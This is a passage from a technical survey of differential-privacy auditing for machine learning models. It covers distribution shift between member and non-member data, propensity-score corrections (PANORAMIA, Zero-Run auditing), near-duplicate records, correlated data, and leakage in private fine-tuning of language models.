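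The actual rate would probably be close to the 3% expected by chance. The published batch size and number of steps imply that training used each sequence about four times on average, if it drew on all 13 trillion tokens. Panda and colleagues' audit of a much smaller model found nothing when each canary appeared about once. A result near chance would not confirm ε = 2, but a high success rate on strings that occur only once would reveal a serious fault in the training code. The audit would require no retraining.

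## Correcting for differences between members and non-members

Most records contain nothing as easy to replace as a click or a random string. An auditor who starts after training usually has some records that the developer used and some that it didn't, and the two sets often differ in ways unrelated to the model.

Suppose a developer takes a public language model whose training text ends in 2020 and fine-tunes it on 500 books from before that year. A fault in the code leaves every parameter unchanged, so the model reveals nothing about the 500 books and its ε for them is zero. An auditor compares these books with 500 books from 2025. The model has a lower loss on the older books because their language and subjects are closer to its original training text. The auditor guesses "member" for the books with low losses and "non-member" for the rest, and gets 900 of the 1,000 right. The one-run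 formula converts this result to ε ≥ 2.02.

The bound is false because publication date, rather than a fair coin flip, determined membership. This is a distribution shift, a systematic difference between members and non-members that reveals membership even without the model.

### Classifiers that never query the model

Researchers made this mistake repeatedly when testing membership inference on large language models. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight published test collections. For each, they built a "blind" classifier, which uses only the text or caption and never queries a model. The blind classifier beat the best published attack on all eight. The table gives results for five of them. AUC is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 50% is chance.

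| Test collection | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages) | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Project Gutenberg (books) | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research papers, February against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

An auditor who took the WikiMIA rates at face value would calculate ε ≥ ln(0.947/0.05) ≈ 2.9, and the Project Gutenberg rates would give 4.0, even though neither classifier had access to a model.

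WikiMIA's members are pages about events before 2017, and its non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards. Checking whether a page mentions a date in 2023 or later was enough to beat the published attacks. Other collections were designed more carefully, but their members and non-members could still be told apart. The Project Gutenberg books all came out between 1850 and 1910, but the website had added the non-members later, after changing the links in its preface from ".htm" to ".html". Even without formatting, the text of the books gave a true positive rate of 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate.

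The LAION-MI dataset contains captions selected so that members and non-members are hard to tell apart on average. However, the non-members' captions were machine-translated into English, and the translation program never produced certain characters. One of these, a non-breaking space, appeared in 0.3% of members and in no non-members. Such a rare difference hardly affects an average, but it matters in an audit, where the attacker can abstain on everything except the most revealing examples.

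Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks only on models whose developers split the data at random before training. A random split removes systematic differences between members and non-members, but an outside auditor cannot randomise the split after the model has been trained. The auditor can instead measure the shift between the two groups and subtract it.

### Subtracting what a blind classifier can do

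Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues (2024), in *PANORAMIA*, take this approach with generated non-members. Their auditor needs only the finished model and part of its training data, and works in four steps:

1. Train a generator on some of the known members and use it to produce artificial photographs or passages of text.
2. Pair each remaining member with an artificial example, and toss a coin to decide which of the two to test.
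3. Train a blind classifier to recognise the real examples.
4. Train a second classifier for the same task, which also sees the audited model's loss on each example.

The second classifier can succeed either by spotting artificial examples or by detecting what the model has memorized, so only its advantage over the blind classifier suggests leakage.

To measure this advantage, Kazmi and colleagues define how closely the generator matches the real data. A generator is c-close if no example is more than e^c times as likely to occur in the real data as to come from the generator. With c = 0, the two distributions are identical. A guess of "member" made without the model is then right with probability at most e^c/(1 + e^c), and one that uses a model with a guarantee of ε is right with probability at most e^(c+ε)/(1 + e^(c+ε)). The definition limits the ratio in only one direction, because a generator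 may produce some absurd examples without harming the test. The method therefore counts only guesses of "member".

The blind classifier's success gives a lower bound on c, and the second classifier's gives one on c + ε. PANORAMIA reports the difference between these bounds, which was 3.60 − 2.44 = 1.16 for an image classifier trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10.

This difference is not a lower bound on ε. The blind classifier shows that c is at least 2.44, but a better classifier might show that it is 3.60, and then the whole result would come from artificial-looking images. To get a valid bound, the auditor would have to subtract an upper bound on c. Kazmi and colleagues call this a major limitation.

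Panda and colleagues conclude that PANORAMIA is not an audit. The later paper on Zero-Run auditing says that PANORAMIA does audit (ε, δ)-differential privacy and treats it as a special case of its own theory. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the subtraction is valid and PANORAMIA fits the later theory if the auditor knows the largest possible c. PANORAMIA does not have that value, so Panda and colleagues are right about its published results.

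Those results were at least plausible. Kazmi and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different privacy guarantees and compared PANORAMIA with a black-box one-run audit that used real non-members.

| Training | Bound on c | Bound on c + ε | PANORAMIA's result | One-run audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 2.44 | 3.87 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| ε = 15 | 2.44 | 3.57 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| ε = 10 | 2.44 | 2.70 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
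| ε = 2 | 2.44 | 1.71 | 0 | 0.05 |
| ε = 1 | 2.44 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show a weakness in the attack. A classifier given the model's loss could do as well as the blind one without using it, so its bound should not fall far below 2.44, but here it fell to 1.71 and 1.41. Kazmi and colleagues had strengthened the blind classifier with the losses of a helper model trained on artificial images, and the attack evidently could not make up for that advantage once privacy noise had made the audited model's losses less informative. A result of zero from PANORAMIA may therefore mean only that the attack was worse than the blind classifier.

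### Propensity scores and the global correction

Zero-Run auditing can use any set of known members and any set of known non-members, without a generator. For each example, the auditor estimates the propensity score π(x), the probability that the example is a member given only its features x. Statisticians developed propensity scores to compare treated and untreated patients when treatment had not been assigned at random.

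The score enters the audit through Bayes' rule. Let P₁ and P₀ again be the probabilities of the observed model with and without the example in the training data. Then

ln(odds of membership, given x and the model) = ln(π(x)/(1 − π(x))) + ln(P₁/P₀).

The first term on the right comes from the features and the second from the model. Differential privacy keeps the second term between −ε and ε. If a fair coin decides membership, π(x) is 0.5, the first term is zero, and the usual one-run limit follows. The formula also requires that each example's membership depends only on its own features, so that knowing which other examples were members doesn't help predict it.

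The simplest correction assumes the worst for every example. If all the scores lie between η and 1 − η, the features can contribute at most ln((1 − η)/η). For scores between 0.2 and 0.8, this is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The auditor runs an ordinary one-run audit and subtracts 1.39 from its bound, so a bound of 2.02 becomes 0.63.

In the example of the old and new books, an auditor can be right 90% of the time from the features of the 500 books alone, so some scores must be at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The penalty is then at least ln 9 ≈ 2.20, which exceeds the false bound of 2.02, so the corrected audit gives no positive bound.

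Under Gaussian differential privacy, the model's own leakage and the differences between members and non-members combine in the same way as separate training steps. Scores between 0.2 and 0.8 count as a μ of 1.68. To show that a model's own μ is at least 0.5, the uncorrected audit would have to give a μ of at least √(0.5² + 1.68²) ≈ 1.76.

The theorem allows a few examples to have scores outside the range but adds their share to δ. If 0.1% of examples fall outside the range in an audit of 1,000, the auditor must make the same allowance as for two expected outright privacy failures, which could eliminate a bound based on a small number of guesses.

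### Discarding guesses that the features make easy

The global correction treats every example as if it were the worst one. If 10 of 1,000 photographs have scores of 0.8 and the rest have scores of 0.5, the auditor still loses 1.39. Zero-Run auditing therefore has a second correction that uses each example's own score.

Write s for the size of the features' contribution, |ln(π(x)/(1 − π(x)))|. For a model with a guarantee of ε, a guess about this example is right with probability at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε−s)). This is higher than the limit for a fair coin, 1/(1 + e^(−ε)), which is the same number as e^ε/(1 + e^ε). To bring it back down, the auditor keeps the guess with probability b and otherwise discards it. The probability that a guess is both right and kept must not exceed the fair-coin limit:

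b · 1/(1 + e^(−ε−s)) ≤ 1/(1 + e^(−ε)).

The largest b that satisfies this is

b = (1 + e^(−ε−s))/(1 + e^(−ε)).

Randomly discarding guesses does not change the accuracy of those that remain. The method works because a discarded guess still counts towards the total, as if it had been wrong. The auditor can then compare the number of remaining correct guesses with the usual binomial distribution.

The table shows the effect when the auditor tests a claim of ε = 1, for which the fair-coin limit is 73.1%. The third column assumes that the model leaks nothing and the attacker guesses from the features.

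| Propensity score | Chance of keeping the guess | Chance that it is right and kept, with no leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 0.8 | 79.8% | 63.9% |
| 0.9 | 76.1% | 68.5% |
| 0.99 | 73.4% | 72.6% |

At a score of 0.5, a model that leaks can raise the success rate from 50% to 73.1% without breaking its guarantee, a difference large enough for an audit to measure. At a score of 0.99, it can raise the rate only from 72.6% to 73.1%. A guess on such an example provides almost no evidence, but it can no longer cause a false alarm.

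The version for trade-off curves, which the experiments use, discards many more guesses. It keeps a guess with probability e^(−s), which is 25% for a score of 0.8 and 1% for a score of 0.99. (The first formula tends to 1 for large ε, although the version's developers describe e^(−s) as its limit.) An attacker who guessed on every example could therefore lose most of the evidence. If the auditor keeps 65% of guesses on average, even a perfect attack would have only about 65% of its guesses counted as right. The attacker should therefore favour examples with scores near 0.5. Zero-Run auditing does this by multiplying the attack's confidence in each guess by the chance of keeping it, and guessing where the product is highest.

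### Estimating the scores

The auditor doesn't know the true propensity scores, so Zero-Run auditing estimates them by training a classifier to separate members from non-members, using features from a public image or text encoder. The classifier must not use the audited model's losses or internal representations, because the audit would then count real leakage as distribution shift and subtract it.

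The bound is valid as long as every estimate is at least as far from 0.5 as the true score, so the estimates do not have to be exact. If the true score is 0.7, an estimate of 0.8 makes the auditor discard too many guesses, which lowers the bound but keeps it valid. An estimate of 0.6 leaves some of the shift in the result, which may then exceed the model's true leakage.

The developers use a bootstrap to allow for sampling error. They resample the propensity classifier's training data with replacement, retrain the classifier and recalculate the privacy bound, keeping the audited model and the attack's scores fixed. After 600 repetitions, they report the 2.5th percentile of the bounds. A further 2.5% error allowance for the audit itself gives a nominal confidence level of 95%. That level holds only approximately, for large samples, and under mathematical conditions that an auditor cannot check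 in practice.

The bootstrap also cannot reveal a difference that every version of the classifier misses. An encoder that summarises the meaning of a passage may well ignore a non-breaking space or an ".html" ending. All 600 classifiers would then give similar scores that are too close to 0.5.

This is another form of the gap that PANORAMIA left open. A classifier can establish a lower bound on the shift, but not an upper bound. The Zero-Run paper accepts that the scores cannot be certified, but points out that other people can refute them. A sceptic can build a stronger blind classifier and run the same audit with ε set to zero. If more of its guesses survive than chance allows, the published scores understated the shift. The paper therefore recommends publishing the propensity model and the audit data along with the result, which may be impossible for an auditor working with a company's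 private records.

The choice of threshold can also bias a post-hoc audit. Dorseuil and colleagues, who study threshold selection rather than the selection of audit data, list work on correcting distribution shift among the papers that do not clearly state how they chose the threshold. In the Zero-Run auditing experiments described below, the attack's rule was chosen on separate tuning data and then fixed. PANORAMIA divides its permitted error among all possible thresholds, which is also valid.

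### A test with a known answer

The developers first tested both corrections on an algorithm whose true leakage they knew. Each of 20,000 candidate records has its own coordinate, and a coin flip determines whether it is included in a sum. The algorithm then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.5 to the sum, which gives μ = 2/3.

They created a shift by giving some candidates an extra feature that indicated, with some error, whether they were members. At level 1, a quarter of the candidates had the feature and it was correct 73% of the time. At level 2, half had it and it was correct 88% of the time. At level 4, all had it and it was correct 98% of the time. The noisy sum stayed the same throughout, so any rise in the measured leakage had to come from the feature.

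The uncorrected bound rose with the shift until it exceeded the true μ of 2/3. Both corrected bounds stayed below the true value at every level of shift. The global correction soon became useless because it applied the full penalty even to candidates with no shift, which made up three-quarters of the total at level 1. The pointwise correction still gave informative bounds under moderate shifts and lost power only under the strongest.

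### Photographs

For CIFAR-10, the developers needed artificial photographs that classifiers could not easily tell from real ones. They generated 104,000 with a diffusion model and selected 50,000 that matched the real training photographs in variety and difficulty. Propensity classifiers could still tell the two sets apart, with an AUC of about 0.64 to 0.68. The pointwise correction kept 55% to 70% of the examples, depending on the classifier.

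They then audited a large image network that they had trained in four ways. Each range below covers four kinds of propensity classifier.

| Training | Parameters trained | Corrected lower bound on μ |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained network, new final layer only | 20,490 | 0.029–0.083 |
| Pre-trained network, larger new classifier on top | 16.8 million | 0.587–0.652 |
| Pre-trained network, all layers | 66.9 million | 0.434–0.507 |
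| Random start, all layers | 66.9 million | 0.576–0.622 |

The order makes sense, since a final layer with 20,490 parameters has little room to memorise 50,000 photographs. After the first few passes through the data, an audit with real held-out photographs gave higher bounds than the corrected audit, which also suggests that the correction had removed most of the shift. If the corrected bounds had been higher, the most likely cause would have been the artificial photographs.

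### Text

The second experiment used GPT-2, fine-tuned on 64-token passages from Wikipedia articles. A separate copy of GPT-2 generated the non-members, as in PANORAMIA. Propensity classifiers again reached an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68. The ranges cover six kinds of classifier.

| Passes through the data | Corrected lower bound on μ | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.172–0.211 | 0.725 |
| 75 | 0.498–0.577 | 1.399 |
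| 150 | 0.670–0.758 | 1.856 |

At δ = 10⁻⁵, the corrected bounds after 150 passes correspond to an ε of about 2.8 to 3.2, and the uncorrected bound to about 9.1. Without the correction, an auditor testing a claim of ε = 8 would have reported a violation that the corrected bounds do not support.

Even the corrected figures may be too high. The generator picked each token from the 200 to which it gave the highest probability. Real text has no such limit, and if just 5% of its tokens fell outside the generator's top 200, about 96% of real passages would contain at least one. Anyone with a copy of the generator could then recognise most of the real passages, so the true propensity scores of those passages would be close to 1. The text encoder summarises a whole passage and probably misses most of this difference. But the audited model began as the same version of GPT-2 as the generator, and its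 loss depends directly on the probability it gives each token. That loss could therefore reflect a difference between real and generated text that the correction does not remove.

The rise over time is more convincing than any single figure. The passages were the same at all three checkpoints, so the difference between members and non-members did not change. The model's loss on held-out real text got worse over the same period, which fits memorisation better than a growing ability to recognise real writing. The developers could settle much of the remaining doubt by running the same audit with held-out real passages in place of the members. The model never trained on those passages, so any bound above zero would have to come from the generated text.

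### What tests on unprotected models can show

None of these image and text models had any privacy protection. Their developers trained them with ordinary methods that add no noise, so no finite μ holds for them.

This means the experiments on photographs and text could not have exposed an invalid bound, however badly the correction failed, because any finite bound is below infinity. Only the Gaussian simulation tested validity, and it used a shift that the developers designed themselves and that a single feature described completely.

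The experiments also do not show that the method can detect leakage from a model trained with DP-SGD. When Kazmi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD, neither PANORAMIA nor a one-run audit with real non-members measured any leakage, and a correction can only lower an audit's estimate.

Zero-Run auditing could still help catch a developer who claims protection that does not exist. If someone had sold the GPT-2 model trained for 150 passes with a documented guarantee of ε = 2, or μ = 0.5, all six corrected bounds would have contradicted the guarantee, provided the scores were right. None would have contradicted a claim of ε = 4.4, or μ = 1, even though the model had no protection.

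### When the two groups barely overlap

The corrections need some examples that could plausibly have been in either group. The developers show what happens without such examples by comparing the Enron emails with emails from the TREC spam collection, which an earlier study of how much text language models reproduce had used as training and comparison data. Propensity classifiers separated the two with an AUC of about 0.98, and more than a third of the scores were below 0.01 or above 0.99. Weighting for the differences reduced the information in 15,223 Enron emails to that of 297. An uncorrected audit would have reported strong leakage, but the corrected bound was zero.

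The scores were already well calibrated, so better estimates would not help. Among emails with a score of 0.9, roughly 90% came from the group that the score predicted. The developers also prove that without any overlap, no valid audit can succeed. For example, one program could answer "yes" to anything that looks like an Enron email. It uses no training data, so it is perfectly private. A second program could answer "yes" to anything that looks like an Enron email and to anything in its training data, so it has no finite ε. If the training data are all Enron emails, the two programs give the same answer to every email in the audit, so an auditor who concluded that the second was not private would have to conclude the same, wrongly, about the first.

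Generated images that look realistic may still overlap too little with real ones. The developers first tried to reuse PANORAMIA's images, which were generated with StyleGAN2. Propensity classifiers distinguished them from real CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUC between about 0.92 and 0.98, and too few examples remained for a useful audit, so the developers built a new set with a diffusion model. The poor overlap also makes PANORAMIA's published CIFAR-10 results harder to trust, because its result depends more on the strength of the blind classifier when the two groups overlap less.

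Even an official test set may fail. iWildCam is a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. One of its test sets comes from the same camera locations as the training data, and its makers describe it as having the same distribution. Classifiers nevertheless told the two apart with an AUC of up to 0.847, and in the worst case the test photographs carried as much information as 14% of their number. The two sets contained different proportions of species, among other differences. (Near-duplicate frames in the collection cause a separate problem, which a propensity score cannot detect.)

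Before looking at the model, an auditor can detect this kind of failure by training a propensity classifier on the two sets, which takes little computing time compared with training a language model. An AUC close to 1 means that the auditor needs different non-members. An AUC close to 0.5 is less conclusive, because another classifier may still separate the sets.

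## When audit data overlaps with or resembles training data

A propensity classifier scores each example separately, so it cannot detect that a withheld photograph was taken one second after a photograph in the training set. Many such pairs can exist even when members and non-members have the same overall distribution. Depending on how related records got into the training data, they can cause an audit to miss real leakage or to report a violation where there is none.

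### Withheld examples with near-copies in training

Take an attack that guesses "member" for 50% of members and 5% of non-members. These rates give ln(0.50/0.05) ≈ 2.30. Now suppose that 20% of the non-members have a near-copy in the training data, and that the model treats them just like members. The false positive rate becomes

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%,

and the result falls to ln(0.50/0.14) ≈ 1.27. The model leaks as much as before, and 1.27 is still a valid lower bound, but an auditor testing a claim of ε = 2 would no longer find a violation.

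The wildlife photographs in iWildCam have this problem even when members and non-members have identical distributions, because the cameras take several frames of the same animal in a row. If an auditor withholds half of the frames at random, there is a 75% chance that a frame in the middle of a sequence has at least one of its two neighbours in the training data. Every frame was equally likely to end up in either set, so its propensity score is 0.5 and adjusting for propensity scores changes nothing. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* warns that such an audit may find little or no leakage even if the model memorises its training data.

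Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured the effect on news articles. They chose 200 articles that had also appeared in slightly different versions, as when newspapers share a story, and 100 with no other version. They fine-tuned 128 copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, including or excluding each article at random. They set the membership inference attack's thresholds using models trained without the other versions, allowing a false positive rate of 1%. When the other versions were in the training data, the attack labelled 99.7% of the excluded articles as members. The ratio of true to false positives fell to 1 from about 62, which would reduce an audit's result from ln 62 ≈ 4.1 to zero.

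An auditor who knows about the other versions can recover some of this by raising the threshold. The AUC for detecting whether the exact article was in the training data was 0.87 without the other versions and 0.75 with them, so the article still had an effect of its own.

Image classifiers lose nearly all of the signal. With eight slightly altered versions of a CIFAR-10 photograph in the training data, the gap between models trained with and without the original fell from 1.34 standard deviations to 0.10. Once a classifier is confident about an image, another copy hardly changes it. Liu and colleagues model this with a simple kernel method, in which the share of a record's effect that remains after k near-copies is

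λ(1 + λ) / ((k + λ)(k + 1 + λ)).

With λ ≈ 3.5, the value that roughly fits their image results, one near-copy leaves 64% of the effect and eight leave 11%.

A language model can keep lowering its loss on an exact sequence each time it sees it, which is probably why more of the signal remains. To check that the task was responsible, the researchers trained the same GPT-2 network on the same records and paraphrases, once to classify the texts and once to predict their words. With the paraphrases in the training data, the AUC for detecting the exact record was 0.53 for classification and 1.00 for word prediction.

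Removing duplicates only partly solves the problem. Liu and colleagues deleted articles whose five-token sequences overlapped by at least 80% with those of another article, then retrained the model. Among articles that were absent from the training data but overlapped by 50% to 70% with a remaining article, the attack still labelled 92% as members, although its nominal false positive rate was 5%. Paraphrases with almost no wording in common raised the false positive rate only to 10%, so shared wording seems to matter much more than shared meaning, at least when the model sees each text once.

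The same effect can lead an investigator to falsely accuse a company of training on a particular article when the model saw only another newspaper's version. Liu and colleagues recommend that investigators give no verdict on the exact record unless they can rule out near-copies. An investigator can still report that the model saw some version of the text, which the attack detected with an AUC of 0.98.

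An auditor with access to the full training data can find the training record most similar to each audit example and drop the examples whose match is too close. The auditor must apply the same rule to members, comparing each one with the other training records. If the auditor drops only non-members, the remaining members will have more close matches in the training data than the remaining non-members, and the bound may be too high.

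### Providers who know the audit set in advance

If a provider knows which examples an auditor will use, it can put all of them, or close variants of them, into the training data. The supposed non-members then look like members, so the audit detects little privacy leakage.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues added eight near-copies of each of 48 photographs, which enlarged the dataset by less than 1%. They scored the attack from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. For the most exposed of the 48 photographs, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.11, while the model's accuracy stayed at 90%. Against their DP-SGD model with ε = 8, the attack scored 0.21 on the same photographs, and that model was only 57% accurate. A provider with a list of the audit images could therefore add near-copies and get a better audit result than it would with real protection, without losing accuracy. A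 separate group of 256 photographs remained as exposed as before the near-copies were added.

Audit data can also overlap with or resemble training data by accident. A public benchmark is a convenient audit set, but copies of it may be on many websites by the time the provider next collects training data. A hospital may withhold some of a patient's scans for a later audit and train on the others without anyone noticing the link.

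An auditor who supplies canaries can reduce the risk by giving the provider only those selected for inclusion by the coin flips. The provider then cannot make near-copies of the withheld canaries, although it may still recognise the included ones and drop them. For a post-hoc audit, the Zero-Run paper suggests using non-members that the provider could not have had at training time, such as later data. The auditor then has to correct for the distribution shift.

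### Attacks that detect a common source

In all of these cases, the related records were in the training data whether or not the audit example was, so they could only hide its effect. When related records enter or leave the training data together, the audit instead overstates the effect of a single example.

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, studied an extreme version in which all the members come from one source and all the non-members from others. Most researchers test membership inference by splitting one dataset at random, but a real training set often comes from one hospital or one school. Humphries and colleagues trained small neural networks with differential privacy and ran standard black-box attacks that had no information about the sources. As a control, they pooled the members and non-members, split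 them again at random and repeated the training and attacks.

A membership inference attack's advantage is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. When members and non-members are independent draws from one distribution, the advantage is provably at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). For negligible δ, this bound is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.005 at ε = 0.01.

| Data | Members | Non-members | Result |
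|---|---|---|---|
| US census records | 10,000 people from one cluster of similar records | 10,000 from the other cluster | Close to a perfect advantage of 1 from ε = 1 upwards |
| Criminal records | 2,000 people from one cluster | 2,000 from the other cluster | About 1 at ε = 10 |
| US census records | 10,000 people, with the share of men varied | 10,000 people, half of them men | With no men, about the same advantage at ε = 0.01 as for a balanced training set without privacy |
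| Heart patients | One of four hospital datasets, with 123 to 303 patients | The other three | Clearly above the control |
| Texas hospital stays | 10,000 from one health region | 10,000 from other regions | A smaller increase over the control |
| Two versions of the 1994 census | 10,000 records prepared by one research group | 10,000 prepared by another | Well above the control, and private training made little difference |

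An auditor who compared the first row with the limit of 0.46 would wrongly report a serious violation at ε = 1. The guarantee applies to training sets that differ in one record, but switching from one cluster to the other changes all 10,000 records.

The attacks mostly detected what kind of person was in the training data. The gender experiment also tested the models on new people with the same mix of men and women as the training set. The models were about as accurate on them as on the members, especially at low ε, so an attack that treats low loss as a sign of membership would probably have labeled many of them members too. When at least three-quarters of the training set were men, the attacks' advantage could be negative. Income was easier to predict for women, so the models did better on the non-members, who included a larger share of women, than on the training data.

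This case differs slightly from the old and new books in the previous section, where anyone could guess membership from the dates. Here the attacker doesn't know in advance which hospital supplied the data but can infer it from the model. Doing so reveals thousands of memberships at once, but they all depend on one choice of hospital, so 20,000 correct guesses amount to a single piece of evidence. This is why the one-run theorem requires a separate coin flip for each record.

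Humphries and colleagues say that their results do not reveal a flaw in differential privacy. They reasonably conclude that random splits underestimate the danger to people whose records share a source. If an attacker learns that a model was trained at one clinic and knows that a person was a patient there, that person's privacy may suffer. But the attacker's advantage in such an experiment does not show whether the training code meets its privacy guarantee for a single record.

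### Linked records and group privacy

Differential privacy gives some protection to a group of linked records, but the protection weakens as the group grows. A group of k linked records can be removed from the training set one record at a time. Each removal can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so k removals can change it by a factor of at most e^(kε). For the group, ε therefore grows to kε, and δ grows to δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

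If a patient has five hospital visits in a training set and the guarantee is ε = 1 per visit, the guarantee for all five together is ε = 5. An attack with a false positive rate of 0.5% can then have a true positive rate of at most 1.4% against one visit, but up to 74% against all five. Humphries and colleagues describe the extreme case, where all n training records are identical and the guarantee weakens to nε, which puts no useful limit on an attack.

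As with repeated canaries, an audit that includes or withholds k linked records with one coin flip gives a bound for the group. A bound of 4 for patients with five visits each shows only that ε is at least 0.8 per visit, ignoring δ. Similarly, withholding whole sequences of wildlife photographs gets rid of the near-copies, but the audit then measures protection for a sequence rather than for a photograph. A group-level bound may be more useful for medical data, where people care about their whole record, provided that the developer's stated ε uses the same unit.

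### What one record's guarantee does not cover

In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that differential privacy does not always limit what an observer can infer about a person's participation when records are correlated. For example, suppose a disease is so contagious that either all ten members of a household have it or none do, and a health agency publishes the household's case count with Laplace noise that gives ε = 0.5. The noise is typically about 3, so an observer can guess whether the true count is 0 or 10 with 96% accuracy, and so learn whether each person is ill. For a single record with even odds beforehand, ε = 0.5 should limit the observer to 62% accuracy.

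Researchers have drawn on such cases to disagree about whether differential privacy assumes either independent records or an attacker who already knows every record but one. In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) trace the dispute to two meanings of "changing one record".

In one example, Ada and her son Byron both answer a survey about a genetic disease. One way to measure what the survey reveals about Ada is to compare cases where her answer is "yes" with cases where it is "no". Byron's answer also tends to differ between those cases, because he inherited some of her genes, so the published result reflects her status through both answers. Unless the records are independent, differential privacy does not guarantee that the probability of a published result differs by at most a factor of e^ε between those cases.

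The other way is to change Ada's answer on the form and leave everything else alone. Byron's answer stays the same, and the probability of any published result changes by at most a factor of e^ε, however closely the two are related. Tschantz and colleagues write this as an intervention, using the "do" notation of causal inference:

Pr[output | do(Ada's record = yes)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[output | do(Ada's record = no)].

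They prove that this holds without any assumption about the other records, and that if it holds for an algorithm under every possible distribution of the data, the algorithm is differentially private. An intervention on Ada's genes, however, would change both her answer and her son's, so its effect could be twice as large.

Under this reading, the household's illness becomes known because ten people's records are in the data, and none of them could have prevented it alone. If one person had removed their record, the count would have been 0 or 9, and the observer would have guessed almost as well.

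Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, make the same argument in a dispute over the 2020 US census. A working paper had found that census data released with differential privacy predicted voters' ethnicity from their names and addresses about as well as the older data did, and concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues reply with the example of smoking. Medical studies showed that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that a 40-year-old man smokes can infer that his risk is higher. The studies did not violate his privacy, because researchers reached that conclusion before he was born.

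The reply correctly describes what differential privacy guarantees, and it fits the census case well because the prediction relies on patterns across whole populations. It is less reassuring for the household of ten, where the "pattern" concerns ten identifiable people. They need a guarantee that treats the household as one record, which in this example requires ten times as much noise.

Under the causal reading, a coin flip that includes or withholds one canary intervenes on that canary alone, so correlated data cannot invalidate a one-run bound. A post-hoc auditor does not randomize inclusion, so correlated data can invalidate the audit.

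Generated non-members can fail here too. The Zero-Run paper points out that the Enron emails contain long threads, in which replies quote earlier messages and the same names recur. A generator that writes each email separately may produce convincing messages, but none of them will have replies in the training data, while a real email may have several. Even if the developer had left the real email out, the model could have learned much of its text from the replies, and the audit would count this as evidence that the email was a member. The bound would then be too high for a single record. Restricting the audit to members with no closely related emails in the training data would reduce the error, but it requires identifying those members first.

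### Fine-tuning data that resembles pretraining data

A private fine-tuning run usually starts from a model trained on public text without privacy protection, so the stated ε covers only the fine-tuning. If a clinic's note also appeared on a public website, the model may have learned it before the private training began.

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, tested how the relation between the two datasets affects leakage. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, which had trained on the Pile, with three kinds of data:

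- passages from books that were in the Pile's training portion;
- books, computer code and Enron emails from the Pile's validation portion, which Pythia had not trained on;
- chat conversations and German Wikipedia text, which differ from most of the Pile.

The researchers fine-tuned models in four ways: changing all the parameters (full fine-tuning), changing only the final layer, training a small set of added parameters (LoRA), and training added inputs that steer the model (prefix tuning). The attack compared the fine-tuned model with a "shadow" model they had trained in the same way on a different part of the same data. The table gives the attack's average AUC, with the first two kinds of data combined as "similar".

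| Method | Different data, ε = 8 | Similar data, ε = 8 | Different data, ε = 0.1 | Similar data, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Final layer only | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that data closer to the pretraining data leak more at the same ε, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. At ε = 8, the whole difference comes from prefix tuning. Without it, the averages are 0.76 for different data and 0.74 for similar data. The chat conversations averaged 0.78, the same as the similar data with prefix tuning included. A weaker attack, which used the original Pythia model for comparison, gave slightly higher results on similar data for all four methods, but the averages were only 0.55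 for similar data and 0.51 for different data.

Exact overlap made almost no difference. At ε = 8, the average AUC was 0.76 for books Pythia had trained on and 0.77 for books it had not. Perhaps the model retained too little of any one passage from an 800-gigabyte collection for the earlier exposure to hide the effect of fine-tuning the way near-copies do.

Most of the results at ε = 0.1 are higher than the guarantee seems to allow. If members and non-members are interchangeable, swapping one for the other amounts to one removal and one addition, so an add/remove ε of 0.1 becomes a replacement ε of at most 0.2. The expected AUC then cannot exceed e^0.2/(1 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.55, apart from a tiny allowance for δ. Seven of the eight averages in the table are above this limit, and one individual result is 0.80. The weaker attack stayed between 0.50 and 0.52.

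The shadow model may explain why the results exceed the limit. If its training data included the non-members in the test, it would fit them unusually well, and the comparison would reveal them even if the fine-tuned model leaked nothing. Marek and colleagues also seem to have reported the best of several attack settings, which would raise the figures somewhat. A fault in the private training could also explain the excess. The researchers treat the results as leakage and recommend an ε below 0.1, but the excess needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

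An auditor of fine-tuning also has to check whether the pretraining data included members and non-members equally. If the members come from the Pile's training portion and the non-members from its validation portion, the original model may already have lower losses on the members. The auditor would then mistake leakage from pretraining for leakage from fine-tuning. When the original model is available, the auditor can run the same audit on it. That model has not been fine-tuned, so any bound above zero must come from pretraining or from differences between the two groups.

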